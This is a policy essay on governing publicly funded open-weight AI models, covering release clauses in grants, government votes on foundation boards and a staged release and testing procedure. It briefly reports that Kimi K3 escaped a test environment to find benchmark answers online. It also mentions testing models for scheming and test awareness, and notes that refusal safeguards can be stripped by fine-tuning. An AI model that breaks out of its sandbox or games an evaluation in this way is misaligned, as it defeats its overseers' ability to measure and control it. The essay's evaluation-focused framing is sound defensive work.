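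A government that funds a model appears to get a defined role only if an agreement specifies one. The grant agreement for OpenGPT-X assigned particular tasks to each of the project's ten German partners. The technical university in Dresden, for instance, was responsible for evaluation. A ministry could use such an agreement to specify who tests the model and who decides on its release. If it only donates computing time, it should expect little control over the model, as was the case for France with BLOOM.

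Sharing authority has drawbacks. A developer from EleutherAI who had taken part in BigScience told researchers that its committees took a lot of time and work, and produced compromise more than agreement. This is a good reason not to have a committee of funders make routine technical choices, but a weaker reason not to share the release decision, which comes up only once per model.

Linåker and colleagues also found it "striking" that the developers said little about responsible practice and safety, apart from copyright and data licensing. The research questions were about collaboration, motivation and governance, so this doesn't prove that the projects ignored safety. But the study therefore offers little guidance on how such projects decide whether a model is safe to release.

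The sample also favours well-known, successful projects. The researchers spoke to developers but not to the governments that paid for some of the work. One of the four researchers works for Hugging Face, which coordinated or developed two of the 14 projects and benefits when people publish models on its platform. The study is therefore better evidence on who makes decisions inside projects than on whether governments should require openness.

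### Whether public money should mean public weights

Linåker and colleagues recommend that governments adopt a principle of "public money, public AI", which would require publicly funded researchers to use permissive licences and release their data, code, models and documentation. The idea comes from software, where European campaigners have long used the slogan "Public Money? Public Code!"

The case for public access is strong for most models. Taxpayers have already paid for the training, and each extra download costs almost nothing. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without relying on a commercial provider. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions. Neither had to ask the model's developers for permission, and outside researchers can examine its weights for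 faults.

A binding promise to publish also protects the public if someone later has a reason to break it. Without one, a company that contributed engineers could press the foundation to keep a successful model for paying customers, or a new government could withhold the model because it generates criticism of ministers. Publication protects users when funding ends, as it did with BLOOM.

But the funder makes this promise when it knows least about the model. Training can produce abilities that nobody planned, and the foundation discovers them only by testing. If the contract already requires publication, the tests can still help the foundation write warnings, but they can't change the decision to publish. The foundation may also spend less on testing, since a bad result would only cause it trouble.

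The think tank CFG makes a version of this objection in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, which argues that governments should allow openness "in proportion to demonstrated safety". Models below certain risk levels would face few restrictions, while developers of stronger ones would need better evidence that they had reduced the risks. For the most capable models, vetted researchers might get access to weights that remain closed to the public.

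One of CFG's own proposals would partly undermine this. It suggests that applicants for computing time at the EU's AI Factories could get preference if they propose open-source approaches. That would give applicants a reason to promise openness before they had anything to test. The EU could avoid the problem by giving preference to applicants who commit to publishing their models unless independent tests reveal a serious added danger.

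The EU has already made a similar promise for a much larger model. According to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), a group led by the Italian company Domyn won a contest in June to build an open-source frontier AI model. CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* describes the prize as up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing resources for a year. The contest was for models with more than 400 billion parameters.

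A model of that size could pose a harder choice than Apertus or Prelude. If it used all 400 billion parameters for each of 15 trillion pieces of text, training would take 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If it used only a tenth of its parameters at a time, it would stay below the threshold. If the model crossed the threshold, the Commission might have to restrict a model it had already announced would be open. Officials could legally do this, but they would have to admit that a prominent EU project had not gone as planned.

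The argument for access is also weaker than it first appears, because taxpayers can benefit from a model through a public service that runs it for them, much as they benefit from publicly funded defence research without reading all of it. They would lose the advantages of holding the weights themselves, but for a model with a high marginal risk, that loss may be smaller than the harm from publishing the weights.

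Another possible compromise is to restrict downloads to certain users. In 2026 the European Commission released a language model for EU institutions and limited access to legal entities based in the EU, as Slator reported. But it chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which normally lets anyone who receives a model pass it on, so the limit controls the first download better than later copies. That may be enough for a model meant for translating and drafting administrative texts, but it would not contain a dangerous model.

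On balance, there should be a strong presumption that models paid for with public money will have public weights, but the foundation needs a way to make exceptions. Exceptions should be hardest to justify for models that are less capable than those already available. If a model would be more capable than any the public can already download, the funder should require evidence before the foundation releases the weights.

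### Two grant clauses

A funder can write either rule into a contract. The first clause obliges the foundation to release:

> The Recipient shall publish the weights of the Model, with its training code and documentation, under the Apache License 2.0 within 60 days of completing training. The Funder shall pay the final 20% of the Grant when the weights are publicly available.

The second obliges it to make a reasoned decision:

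> Within 120 days of completing training, the Recipient shall decide whether to publish the weights of the Model, widen access in stages, or withhold them. Before deciding, it shall obtain a written evaluation from a tester independent of the Recipient and the Funder. The evaluation shall compare the Model with the most capable open-weight models then available. The Recipient shall publish the weights unless the evaluation gives specific grounds to expect substantial additional harm. It shall publish its decision and reasons, leaving out only details that would be dangerous to publish. If it withholds the weights, it shall review the decision every six months. The Funder shall pay the final 20% of the Grant when the Recipient has published its decision and reasons, whatever the decision.

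Suppose a foundation has a €20 million grant and finds, 40 days after training, that its model writes working exploits better than any open model. Under the first clause, it has 20 days to publish. If it refuses, it breaks the contract, loses €4 million and may have to repay money it has already spent. It can ask the funder for a waiver, but then the funder's officials decide whether to release the model, probably in private and without the rules that govern the foundation's own decisions.

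The second clause gives the foundation another 80 days to have the result checked, offer the model to defenders first and try to reduce the dangerous ability. If it withholds the weights, it still receives the €4 million. When other open models catch up, the marginal risk of releasing the weights falls, and a six-month review may lead to publication.

The second clause has its own weaknesses. A foundation could exaggerate a risk to protect a commercial partner, which is why the clause makes publication the default and requires specific grounds for any exception. The funder also has to pay for an independent evaluation and keep the staff employed for longer. "Substantial additional harm" is open to interpretation, so the parties should agree before training on which abilities to test and which results would justify delay.

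For a small model that adapts existing open weights to a minority language, the first clause is usually the better choice. It costs little to follow, is easy to enforce, and prevents a partner from keeping the model to itself. A short exception would cover unexpected safety problems. The second clause suits an expensive new model, or any model whose developers hope to match the best open ones.

The funder should choose the clause before it announces the project. If a minister has already promised the country an open model, the foundation will find it hard to withhold the weights even if the contract allows it. The minister can avoid this by promising a publicly funded model and a public decision on its release.

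## Setting seats, votes and advisory rights

A foundation can give governments a voice in six main ways, and it can combine them.

| Form | What it lets a government do | What it does not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Observer seat | Attend meetings, read the papers and speak | Voting, or demanding a reply |
| Advisory council | Send the board an opinion, often jointly with other governments | Demanding a reply |
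| Advice the board must answer | Get written reasons, and perhaps force the board to find a larger majority | Stopping a board that has the votes |
| Ordinary vote | Help pass or defeat a proposal | Stopping a majority |
| Blocking vote | Stop a proposal | Passing one alone |
| Casting vote | Break a tie | Changing any other result |

A casting vote is used to break ties, and a board with nine votes can tie only if someone is absent or abstains. An observer seat can be more useful to a government, because the observer learns about a planned release while there is still time to object.

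### How ICANN's governmental committee works

ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) shows how much weight advice can carry without becoming a vote. In March 2026 it had 184 governments as members and 41 intergovernmental organisations as observers, according to ICANN's *Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC)* (2026). It also appoints a non-voting liaison, who attends board meetings and sees the directors' papers. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) and the GAC's *Operating Principles* (2025) set out the procedure:

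1. The board tells the committee about proposals that raise public policy issues. The committee can also raise an issue itself.
2. The governments look for consensus, which means general agreement without any formal objection. If even one government formally objects, the chair passes on the full range of views instead.
3. The committee sends the board its advice with reasons, usually in the statement it issues after each of its three yearly meetings.
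4. The board considers the advice. If it decides to act differently, it must tell the committee why.
5. The board can reject consensus advice only by a vote of at least 60%. The two sides must then try in good faith to find a solution that both accept.
6. If they fail, the board can go ahead, but it must explain in its final decision why it did not follow the advice.

The 60% threshold requires at most one more vote than an ordinary majority at any permitted attendance. ICANN's board has 16 voting directors, and the bylaws count only those present. If all 16 attend, an ordinary majority is nine votes and 60% is ten. If ten attend, both are six.

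ICANN's *Proposed Bylaws Amendments* (2014) contained a much stronger rule, under which the board could go against the committee's advice only if two-thirds of all eligible directors agreed, whether or not they were present. With 12 of the 16 directors at a meeting, 11 would have had to agree, compared with eight today. CircleID's *Radical Shift of Power Proposed at ICANN* (2014), a critical commentary, called this a "governmental veto". ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016) set out a compromise that lowered the threshold and applied it only to consensus advice. It also stated that the compromise gave the board no new obligation to implement governments' advice.

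One extra vote can still matter. In 2011 the board approved .xxx, a domain for pornography, against governmental advice. Nine directors voted in favour, three voted against and four abstained, according to the BTW Media commentary *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one*. Nine of 16 is 56%, so the board would have been one vote short under today's rule if the advice had counted as consensus advice.

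ICANN also limits what governments can do after the board has followed their advice. ICANN's main constituent groups, including the GAC, can jointly challenge certain board decisions. If the board acted on the GAC's consensus advice, the GAC has no vote on a challenge to that decision. A challenge that would normally need the support of four groups then needs only three. A model foundation could apply the same principle by keeping governments that advised against a release off the panel that hears the developer's appeal.

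### The dispute over .amazon

In 2012 the company Amazon applied to run the domain .amazon, along with Chinese and Japanese versions. Brazil and Peru objected that this would give a private company control of the name of a region they share with six other countries, and prevent the domain from serving the public interest of the people who live there. ICANN's initial review gave the application full marks and found the name was not on its list of protected geographic names. But in July 2013 the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) advised by consensus that the applications should not proceed, and in May 2014 a committee acting for the board rejected them.

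Amazon took the case to independent review and won. The International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2017) found that the board had given the governments' advice "complete deference" when it should have judged for itself whether there was a good public policy reason to refuse. ICANN's rules created a strong presumption in favour of consensus advice, but the board had treated that presumption as conclusive. Governments did not then have to give reasons for their advice, but the board had to give reasons for its decision and could not simply cite the advice. The GAC had also acted unfairly by not letting Amazon submit a written statement.

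The board then asked the GAC for its reasons. The GAC had none to add and advised more negotiations, which failed. In May 2019 the board accepted Amazon's latest offer (ICANN, *Consideration of Amazon Corporation's Proposal on ACTO Member States Continuing Concerns*, 2019). The company would reserve nine domain names for non-commercial use by the Amazon countries and block up to 1,500 names important to the region's culture. The countries still objected because they wanted a share in governing the domain.

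The original refusal came before the 60% rule existed, and in 2019 the board concluded that it was not going against the GAC's latest advice, which had only asked for negotiations, so the case did not test that rule. The case tested whether a board can treat governments' advice as a decision. If a model foundation withholds a model and gives no reason except that three ministries asked it to, the developer could make the same complaint as Amazon. The foundation should require governments to give reasons, let the developer answer them, and record its own judgement.

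The board has since used the rejection procedure. In June 2024 the GAC gave advice on a programme to support applicants for new domains. The board opened formal talks in July, met the governments in September, and on 24 October accepted a compromise on one point and rejected the other, according to ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2024). The process took 129 days. An earlier disagreement took longer. In June 2023 the GAC asked the board to avoid auctions between commercial and non-commercial applicants for the same domain, according to ICANN (2024). BTW Media reports that the board rejected this advice in January 2025 but adopted a substitute that both sides had accepted, which lets applicants name a second choice to avoid a contest.

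Delays like these would give governments more power over a model than over a domain name. The second grant clause suggested earlier gives a foundation 120 days to decide, and talks as long as those of 2024 would take all of that time. A foundation should limit the talks to perhaps 30 days and hold them before it publishes anything. ICANN's bylaws put the vote before the talks, but talks would be useless if the weights were already public.

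BTW Media also argues that the procedure creates "veto pressure", because directors may drop a proposal early to avoid delay and diplomatic trouble. This is plausible but hard to measure. If a board never rejects its governments' advice, the advice may have been good or the directors may have been reluctant to oppose it.

### Advisory councils in software foundations

Software foundations' rules give less weight to governments' advice, so its influence depends on what else the governments control. At NIIS, the Nordic association, the member states can back up their officials' advice with their own votes. At the Matrix.org Foundation, France's main leverage is the fee it pays and its importance as a user. Government advisers to MOSIP, the Indian identity project, have no membership to use as leverage.

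Users can put pressure on a software foundation by threatening to leave, because it needs them and their money for years. That threat is weaker against a model foundation that is about to release a model, since a government that leaves in protest cannot stop the release or avoid its effects. A council for a model foundation therefore needs stronger written rights than these groups have. It should see a proposed release at the same time as the board, and the board should have to respond to the council's advice before deciding.

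However, the council should not copy ICANN's definition of consensus, which requires every government to agree. That rule makes sense when 184 governments might otherwise outvote each other on matters of national law. On a council of five, the developer's home government could strip any warning of its special status by objecting. A better rule would require the board to answer any advice that at least two governments support, and to publish any dissent from the others alongside it.

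### Measuring power on a nine-vote board

A government's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its power. The Banzhaf index instead measures power by how often a voter's support turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

Suppose governments form a bloc with three votes on a nine-vote board, and six other members have one vote each. The six can divide for and against a proposal in 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 ways. If a proposal needs five votes, the bloc decides the result whenever two, three or four of the six are in favour, which happens in 15 + 20 + 15 = 50 combinations. Each of the other members is decisive in 10 of the 64 ways the bloc and the remaining five members can vote. The total number of decisive combinations is 50 + (6 × 10) = 110, so the bloc has 50/110, or about 45%, of the power with a third of the votes.

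A higher threshold changes the picture:

| Votes needed | Combinations that fail even with the bloc | Combinations the bloc decides | Combinations that pass without the bloc | Bloc's share of total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 50 | 7 | 45% |
| 6 | 22 | 41 | 1 | 38% |
| 7 | 42 | 22 | 0 | 27% |

If proposals need seven votes, the bloc's share of voting power falls to about 27%, even though nothing can pass without it. The index combines the power to pass proposals with the power to block them. The bloc needs four allies to pass anything, and any three other members can also block. A government that mainly wants to prevent a dangerous release should look at how many combinations of members can pass a proposal without it, while one that wants models published should put more weight on the combinations that fail even with its support.

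The index also treats every combination as equally likely, but members with similar interests tend to vote together. Suppose four of the six other members are companies that always agree. If five votes are needed, the companies can win with any one ally, while the governments need either the companies or both of the remaining members. The governments' share of the power drops from 45% to 17%, the same as that of each remaining member, which has only one vote. If seven votes are needed, the governments and the companies can each block any decision, and the other two members have no influence. A government should therefore find out who the other six members are before it accepts three votes out of nine.

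### What happens when the board cannot agree

The effect of a blocking vote depends on the default, which is what happens when no proposal gets enough votes. Suppose the board needs seven votes to act. Six votes, including the government's three, are for holding a model back, and the other three are for publishing it. Neither side has seven, so the default determines whether the model is published.

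Suppose three of a board's nine members want to release a model's weights, six want to withhold them, and a proposal needs more than six votes to pass. If the default is to withhold, the board votes on a proposal to release, which fails with three votes, and the weights stay private. If the default is to release, the board votes on a proposal to withhold, which fails with six votes, and the foundation publishes the weights even though most members oppose it.

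A government can therefore weaken its own position by demanding a high threshold for every decision. If the funding contract requires the foundation to publish within 60 days, as in the first grant clause described earlier, release is the default, and a blocking vote protects whoever wants to publish. The government should check both the contract and the by-laws, since either may set the default.

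The default outcome of a deadlocked vote should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. If a model's marginal risk may be high, the default should be to hold it, because the foundation can reverse a hold later but can't recall released weights. If the marginal risk is low, the default should be to release the model, since otherwise three members could keep a useful model from everyone else. The independent evaluation can determine which default applies if the foundation agrees on the criteria before anyone sees the results. Without an evaluation, the default should be to hold.

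A hold should also expire or become easier to end. For example, a release might need seven votes at first but only six if the board votes again after 60 days. The government bloc could stop the release for those 60 days, but after that the other six members could overrule it if they all agreed.

### Dividing seats among several governments

If seven governments join a foundation that reserves three votes for them, they have to decide who casts those votes. They could elect three governments for fixed terms, with no country holding more than one seat. ICANN's bylaws spread its ordinary board seats by region. Each of five regions must have at least one director, and none may have more than five, not counting the president. A model foundation with members on several continents could spread its government seats in a similar way. Whoever holds the seats when an evaluation starts should keep them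 until the release decision, so that nobody can delay a vote until a friendlier government takes a seat.

The governments must also choose between voting separately and voting as a bloc. On a nine-vote board where decisions need five votes, three governments with one vote each have 33% of the power between them if they vote separately and 45% if they vote as a bloc. But a bloc needs its own rule for disagreements. If two of the three governments can commit all three votes, they can block a release that the third supports.

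Requiring the governments to agree first creates a different problem, because one dissenting government could then block a release. Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws* describes a proposal that the GAC should abstain from using its formal powers when its members cannot reach consensus. Under the same rule, three governments on a board that needs seven of nine votes would all abstain if one of them dissented, which would have the same effect as three votes against.

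It is better for the three governments to vote separately on release decisions. Together they can still block a proposal that needs seven votes, but none of them can block it alone or use another country's vote. Their citizens can also see how each government voted.

### When an official should abstain

ICANN's bylaws bar directors from voting on matters in which they have a material and direct financial interest. Directors must also declare their relevant affiliations every year. In January 2024 the board extended the work of its subcommittee on conflicts of interest beyond the new domain programme, according to ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings* (2024).

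A financial test misses many of an official's conflicts. An official may have nothing to gain personally from a release, but their ministry may have promised the public an open model or signed a contract that depends on one. National law may add its own rules. US federal conflict-of-interest law, for instance, normally treats an organisation's financial interests as those of any official who sits on its board, with an exemption for officials who serve on a non-profit's board as part of their job.

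A model foundation should require an official to abstain in at least these cases:

- The official, a close relative or a recent employer stands to gain or lose money.
- The official's agency has a contract or grant whose value depends on the result.
- The official will later have to judge the same release as a regulator or evaluator.

Officials need not abstain from a vote because their government has a policy on open models, since the seat exists to represent such views. But an official who sits as a director may be unable to represent the government. ICANN's directors must act in what they believe are the organisation's best interests, not as representatives of whoever nominated them, and company and charity laws often impose a similar duty. A minister who wants to instruct a delegate should therefore ask for a vote in a members' meeting or a seat on an advisory council. Otherwise the delegate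 may have to choose between the minister's orders and a legal duty to the foundation.

The by-laws must also adjust the threshold when a member abstains because of a conflict of interest. If all three government delegates have to step aside and a release still needs seven votes, the other six members cannot approve it. The foundation should apply the required share to the members eligible to vote. Seven-ninths of six is about 4.7, so a release would need five votes. A delegate who is eligible but chooses not to take a position should still count towards the total, or abstaining would become an easy way to let a release through without accepting responsibility.

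### Publishing the votes

ICANN's board must publish its resolutions within two business days. When it acts on a policy that substantially affects the internet or outsiders, the minutes must also include its reasons, how each director voted, and a separate statement from any director who wants to make one. Under the bylaws, a director who was present is presumed to have agreed unless the minutes record a dissent or abstention, or the director files one promptly. The board can keep some matters confidential, but it must explain why in general terms.

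These rules would suit a model foundation with small changes. The foundation should publish the result, the number of people eligible to vote, each person's vote and the reason for each abstention. Readers need these details to check whether a vote reached a special majority. ICANN's published resolution of October 2024 gives no vote count, so it does not show how close the board came to the 60% threshold. The foundation can leave out details that would help an attacker, but it rarely needs to hide how each person voted.

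Governments should also publish the advice they gave, so that nobody mistakes their presence on the board for approval.

### Whether stakeholder groups should have vetoes

*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes giving much more power to people outside government and industry. The form of participation would depend on the risk. Low-risk uses of AI would need only public comments and hearings, while medium-risk uses would need citizen panels and workshops. High-risk uses would need binding co-governance, in which stakeholder groups share formal authority, with veto rights and a way to appeal. The paper lists seven kinds of participants: technical practitioners, academics, democratic representatives, civil society, industry, affected communities and international partners.

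Supporters of a veto mainly argue that each group has knowledge the others lack, and that consultation lets experts listen politely and then ignore the other groups, which a veto makes impossible. The case is particularly strong for open weights because a release cannot be undone.

Vetoes make deadlock more likely. Suppose each of seven groups would approve 90% of proposed releases. If they decided independently, all seven would approve only 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or 48%, of them. In practice they would see the same evidence and agree more often, but a group could also threaten a veto to win something unrelated. Industry would have a veto too, so a company's representatives could prevent the foundation from withholding a model if the default were release or if a veto could stop any decision.

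Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that groups may act strategically, that an organisation may lack the resources for deliberation, and that it is unclear how to identify a community's legitimate representatives. The last problem is serious for a veto, since an unelected person could block something that millions of people want to use. The proposal is also untested, and Sahoo and Chhawacharia leave its validation to future work.

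If a model could cause widespread harm, a few months of deadlock may be better than a quick majority vote. But seven permanent vetoes would make it too easy to stop a release and too hard to correct a mistaken hold. A temporary veto would keep most of the benefit. Any group could delay a high-risk release once, for up to 60 days, by giving specific written reasons. The board would have to answer those reasons and could then release the model with six of its nine votes. The veto would apply only to decisions to release a model, so no group could use it to force a release.

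## Deciding on a release, step by step

A board needs good evidence to vote sensibly on a release. The foundation therefore needs a fixed procedure that sets out, before anyone sees a result, what to test, what to compare the model with and who may use it in the meantime. The US government has tried to set up a similar procedure for open models as a whole.

### The American cycle of collecting, evaluating and acting

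In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department what to do about powerful models whose weights anyone can download. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, answered in July 2024. It considered restricting such weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring because, FedScoop reported, it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

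NTIA recommended a cycle of three steps:

1. Collect evidence on the abilities, risks and benefits of open models, and on how far they trail closed ones. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* notes that this could include compulsory audits "if appropriate".
2. Evaluate the evidence by comparing indicators of risk with specified thresholds.
3. Act on the result, through rules aimed at the relevant part of the industry.

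The second step was the weakest because NTIA left the thresholds for later and considered marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" to quantify. The cycle also has the government monitor the whole market, so it might learn that a model had crossed a threshold only after the developer had published it. A foundation can avoid this problem by completing the cycle for each model before releasing it.

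President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His own June 2026 order revived the idea of a threshold but made it secret. Tom's Hardware reported that three agencies, including the National Security Agency, would build a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify for a voluntary 30-day review.

The treatment of open models has been unstable. By 13 August the White House was preparing to narrow the exemption described earlier so that the framework would cover open models that reach the frontier, according to a WIRED report relayed in PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). The government finalised the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether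 it would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A foundation with several governments as members needs to know this before it submits a model.

### Nine steps and the public body's part in each

| Step | What a public body can do | What it should not do | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | Ask what the release is for and who would benefit | Announce a release date | The launch has a date before the tests do |
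| 2. Sorting by capability | Share its own estimates of what the best open models can do | Rely on size or nationality | Every model lands in the lowest-risk group |
| 3. Testing | Test for dangers that require secret knowledge to assess | Test only the version that refuses harmful requests | Testers get access a few days before the deadline |
| 4. Safeguards | Pay a team to try to remove them | Treat refusals as lasting protection | Nobody has measured what removal would cost |
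| 5. Limited access | Nominate defenders, such as hospital security teams | Reserve early access for its own agencies | Access widens on schedule, whatever testers find |
| 6. Decision | Vote or advise under the agreed rules | Change the criteria after seeing the results | The board has only one realistic option |
| 7. Written reasons | Publish its own advice | Ask the board to rely on evidence it cannot see | The same text would fit any model |
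| 8. Publication | Alert its cybersecurity agency beforehand | Promise that the model is safe | Users cannot tell the original from an altered copy |
| 9. Follow-up | Collect incident reports and investigate | Suggest that anyone can recall the weights | Reports arrive but nobody has to act on them |

### Proposing a release and sorting the model

The proposal should identify the exact version of the weights, the other components the foundation would publish, the licence, the expected users and any legal filings. It should also name the most capable open models that people could use instead, because later comparisons depend on them. The developers should first draft the proposal before training, while they can still leave out dangerous data.

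Thorough testing is expensive, so the foundation should first run a few quick benchmarks and put the model in one of three groups: clearly behind the best open models, about level with them, or ahead. It should do this separately for hacking, biology and other dangerous subjects, because a model can be ordinary in one and exceptional in another.

Kimi K3 is an example. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI scored it at 32% on a set of exploit-writing tasks, against 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the open model with the strongest hacking ability. In the simulated network attack described earlier, Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average. Because it was ahead of the best open model, though well behind the best closed ones, a foundation should have put it through every remaining step of the release decision.

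Sorting also helps the foundation choose between more options than publishing and withholding. *Beyond the Binary*, which CFG completed in July 2025 and posted as a paper in February 2026, proposes a tiered scheme with four possible outcomes:

- Anyone can download the weights, which may remain appropriate for most models.
- Only verified researchers can download them, much as UK Biobank gives health data only to approved applicants.
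- Researchers can experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they never hold the weights.
- Nobody outside gets access, because no form of release is safe enough.

The scheme gives a board useful options but leaves the thresholds between them to be set by AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A foundation that adopts the scheme today must therefore set its own thresholds.

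Verified downloads are also risky, because one careless or dishonest researcher can put the weights on a public site. The foundation should allow them only if it could tolerate a leak, and use a sandbox for more dangerous models.

The foundation must describe the danger before it can classify a model. *Beyond the Binary* compares two 2025 reports on biological misuse. The US National Academies focused on specialised design tools, such as those for proteins, while the research organisation RAND focused on general language models. Both found that the AI systems of the time could not fully automate the creation of a biological threat, but RAND presented the danger as more urgent. A board that asked only whether AI poses a biological risk could have come away with either view of how urgent the danger was.

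### Testing what a release would add

Decisions on open releases are usually based on marginal risk. The American company Thinking Machines assessed this for two models, Inkling, which it introduced in July 2026, and the smaller Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond existing open models. It ran three kinds of test.

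First, its own staff tested the models' knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their ability to apply it. They also tried direct requests for harmful content, tasks in which the models used software tools, and harmful prompts paired with harmless ones that looked similar. The paired prompts covered text, images and audio in 17 languages. The harmless prompts were included because a useless model that refused every request would look safe if tested only on harmful ones.

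Second, four outside organisations got early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for instance about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

Third, the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. These versions remained comparable to existing open models. This is the most important of the three tests for an open release, because anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it the same way, and testing only the original model mostly measures how often it refuses.

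The company concluded that a release was unlikely to add material risk. Its method is a good model for a foundation, but its account is weaker as evidence because it omits the scores and the threshold for a material difference. A foundation should set that threshold in advance and publish it with the result.

The testers should also imitate a more determined attacker, using a fixed budget. Training a model to comply reveals the abilities it already has, but an attacker could also train it on hacking examples or laboratory protocols. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, 5,000 hours would cost $10,000, which a criminal group could afford. If the testers make the model much more dangerous for that sum, the board should judge the release by the more dangerous version.

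Testers must also watch how a model gets its answers. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A score obtained this way is a poor measure of the ability the benchmark was meant to test. Testers should cut off access to the answers and read the records of what the model did.

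A more basic objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small increases can add up. If each new open model is 5% more capable than the last, and every developer considers 5% immaterial, the tenth new model will be about 63% more capable than the original. A foundation can guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed reference, such as the best open model of a year earlier. If the total increase is large, the board should investigate even when the latest step is small.

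### Safeguards that might survive a download

Research that Thinking Machines cites helps explain why refusal training is easy to undo. People can get past refusals with specially constructed text, or remove them by suppressing a single pattern in the model's internal activity. Other work found that refusal training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Refusals may still stop a casual user, but the board should assume that a serious attacker will remove them.

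Researchers are trying to build stronger protection into the weights. One method, Tampering Attack Resistance, trains a model so that its safeguards are harder to undo with later fine-tuning. Another, Deep-Lock, encrypts the parameters so that only people with a key can use them. *Beyond the Binary* describes both as promising but early. A foundation that uses such a method should publish how much time, data and computing power its testers needed to defeat it, so that others can judge how well the model resists tampering.

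Filtering the training data may work better. Thinking Machines suggests it could suit biology, where much of the relevant knowledge is specific experimental findings that a model learns from particular documents. Early studies found that removing such documents reduced dangerous abilities and left unrelated ones intact. But a sufficiently capable model might still work out the missing information.

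Moonshot tried this with hacking before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its engineers had noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws with more training, although they had not set out to teach it this. Maier explains that they traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

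They then measured how the removal affected the model's ability to exploit recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In each task, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had up to three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version for release solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal.

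The filtered Kimi failed twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one, 19% compared with 9.5%. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% in Moonshot's tests, so the unfiltered Kimi would have ranked above it, while the filtered one ranked below. A foundation using marginal risk could reasonably treat the two versions differently.

But the filtered model was still very good at writing exploits. Its predecessor had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, so the new model scored almost 48 percentage points higher even with the security material removed. Hacking ability seems to come partly from general skill at coding, which no developer wants to remove. The result supports filtering as one precaution, but it would not justify publishing a model that was otherwise too dangerous. Moonshot's comparison also does not show how much of the lost ability someone could restore by fine-tuning.

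Moonshot's release principle is also weaker than a marginal-risk test. The company aims not to publish open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). The absolute frontier includes closed models, whose owners can monitor and block users. A model could therefore be far better at hacking than any the public can download and still satisfy the principle if one closed model is better. A foundation should first compare its model with other open ones.

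A public body can ask for the same comparison between models trained with and without the dangerous data, since few developers publish one. It should also ask what will happen to the unfiltered version. That version is more dangerous, so the foundation should delete it after the test or guard it as closely as any model it has decided to withhold.

### Widening access in stages

Thinking Machines recommends choosing, at each point, the most open option that the evidence supports. A strong model might go through these stages:

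1. Selected defenders use the model through a monitored service and repair the weaknesses it finds.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the developer's machines, for example to detect attacks.
3. Vetted safety researchers examine its internals.
4. The public uses it through a monitored service.
5. Anyone can download the weights.

A model does not have to reach the last stage. Anthropic used the first stage in April 2026, when it gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. In the second stage, users can adapt the model to their own data, which preserves much of the value of open weights, and the developer can still cut them off. This stage also allows more misuse than an ordinary service would. Thinking Machines has a commercial reason to recommend it, because the company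 sells hosted fine-tuning, but the technical argument for it is sound.

The company did not go through all these stages with Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Inkling's weights were already public when the model debuted, while Inkling-Small began as a preview, with its weights to follow after testing. That was reasonable for models that were not at the frontier, but it provides little evidence about whether a developer would stop halfway if a stage produced bad results.

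Thinking Machines acknowledges that its framework is not a complete release standard. It has yet to specify what evidence justifies moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, and when to pause. A foundation could start, for example, with a rule that access widens after 30 days if the defenders have repaired the most serious flaws they found, monitoring has revealed no new kind of serious misuse, and no tester has an unanswered objection. If any condition is not met, the current stage continues and the board sets a new date.

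Moonshot's two staged releases worked more like a countdown, with the weights due about 11 days after each launch, whereas the developers in the Swiss software tests described earlier had 90 days to repair flaws in their software. An obvious problem can come to light in 11 days, but few organisations could test, repair and update their systems in that time.

Governments will want their own agencies among the first users. Tom's Hardware reports that under the American order, developers who opt in show their models to federal agencies before other trusted partners, and the agencies help choose those partners. That arrangement is for a national review, and would cause resentment in an international foundation. Each member government could instead nominate defenders, and a panel could choose among them based on how many people their systems serve and how quickly they can make repairs.

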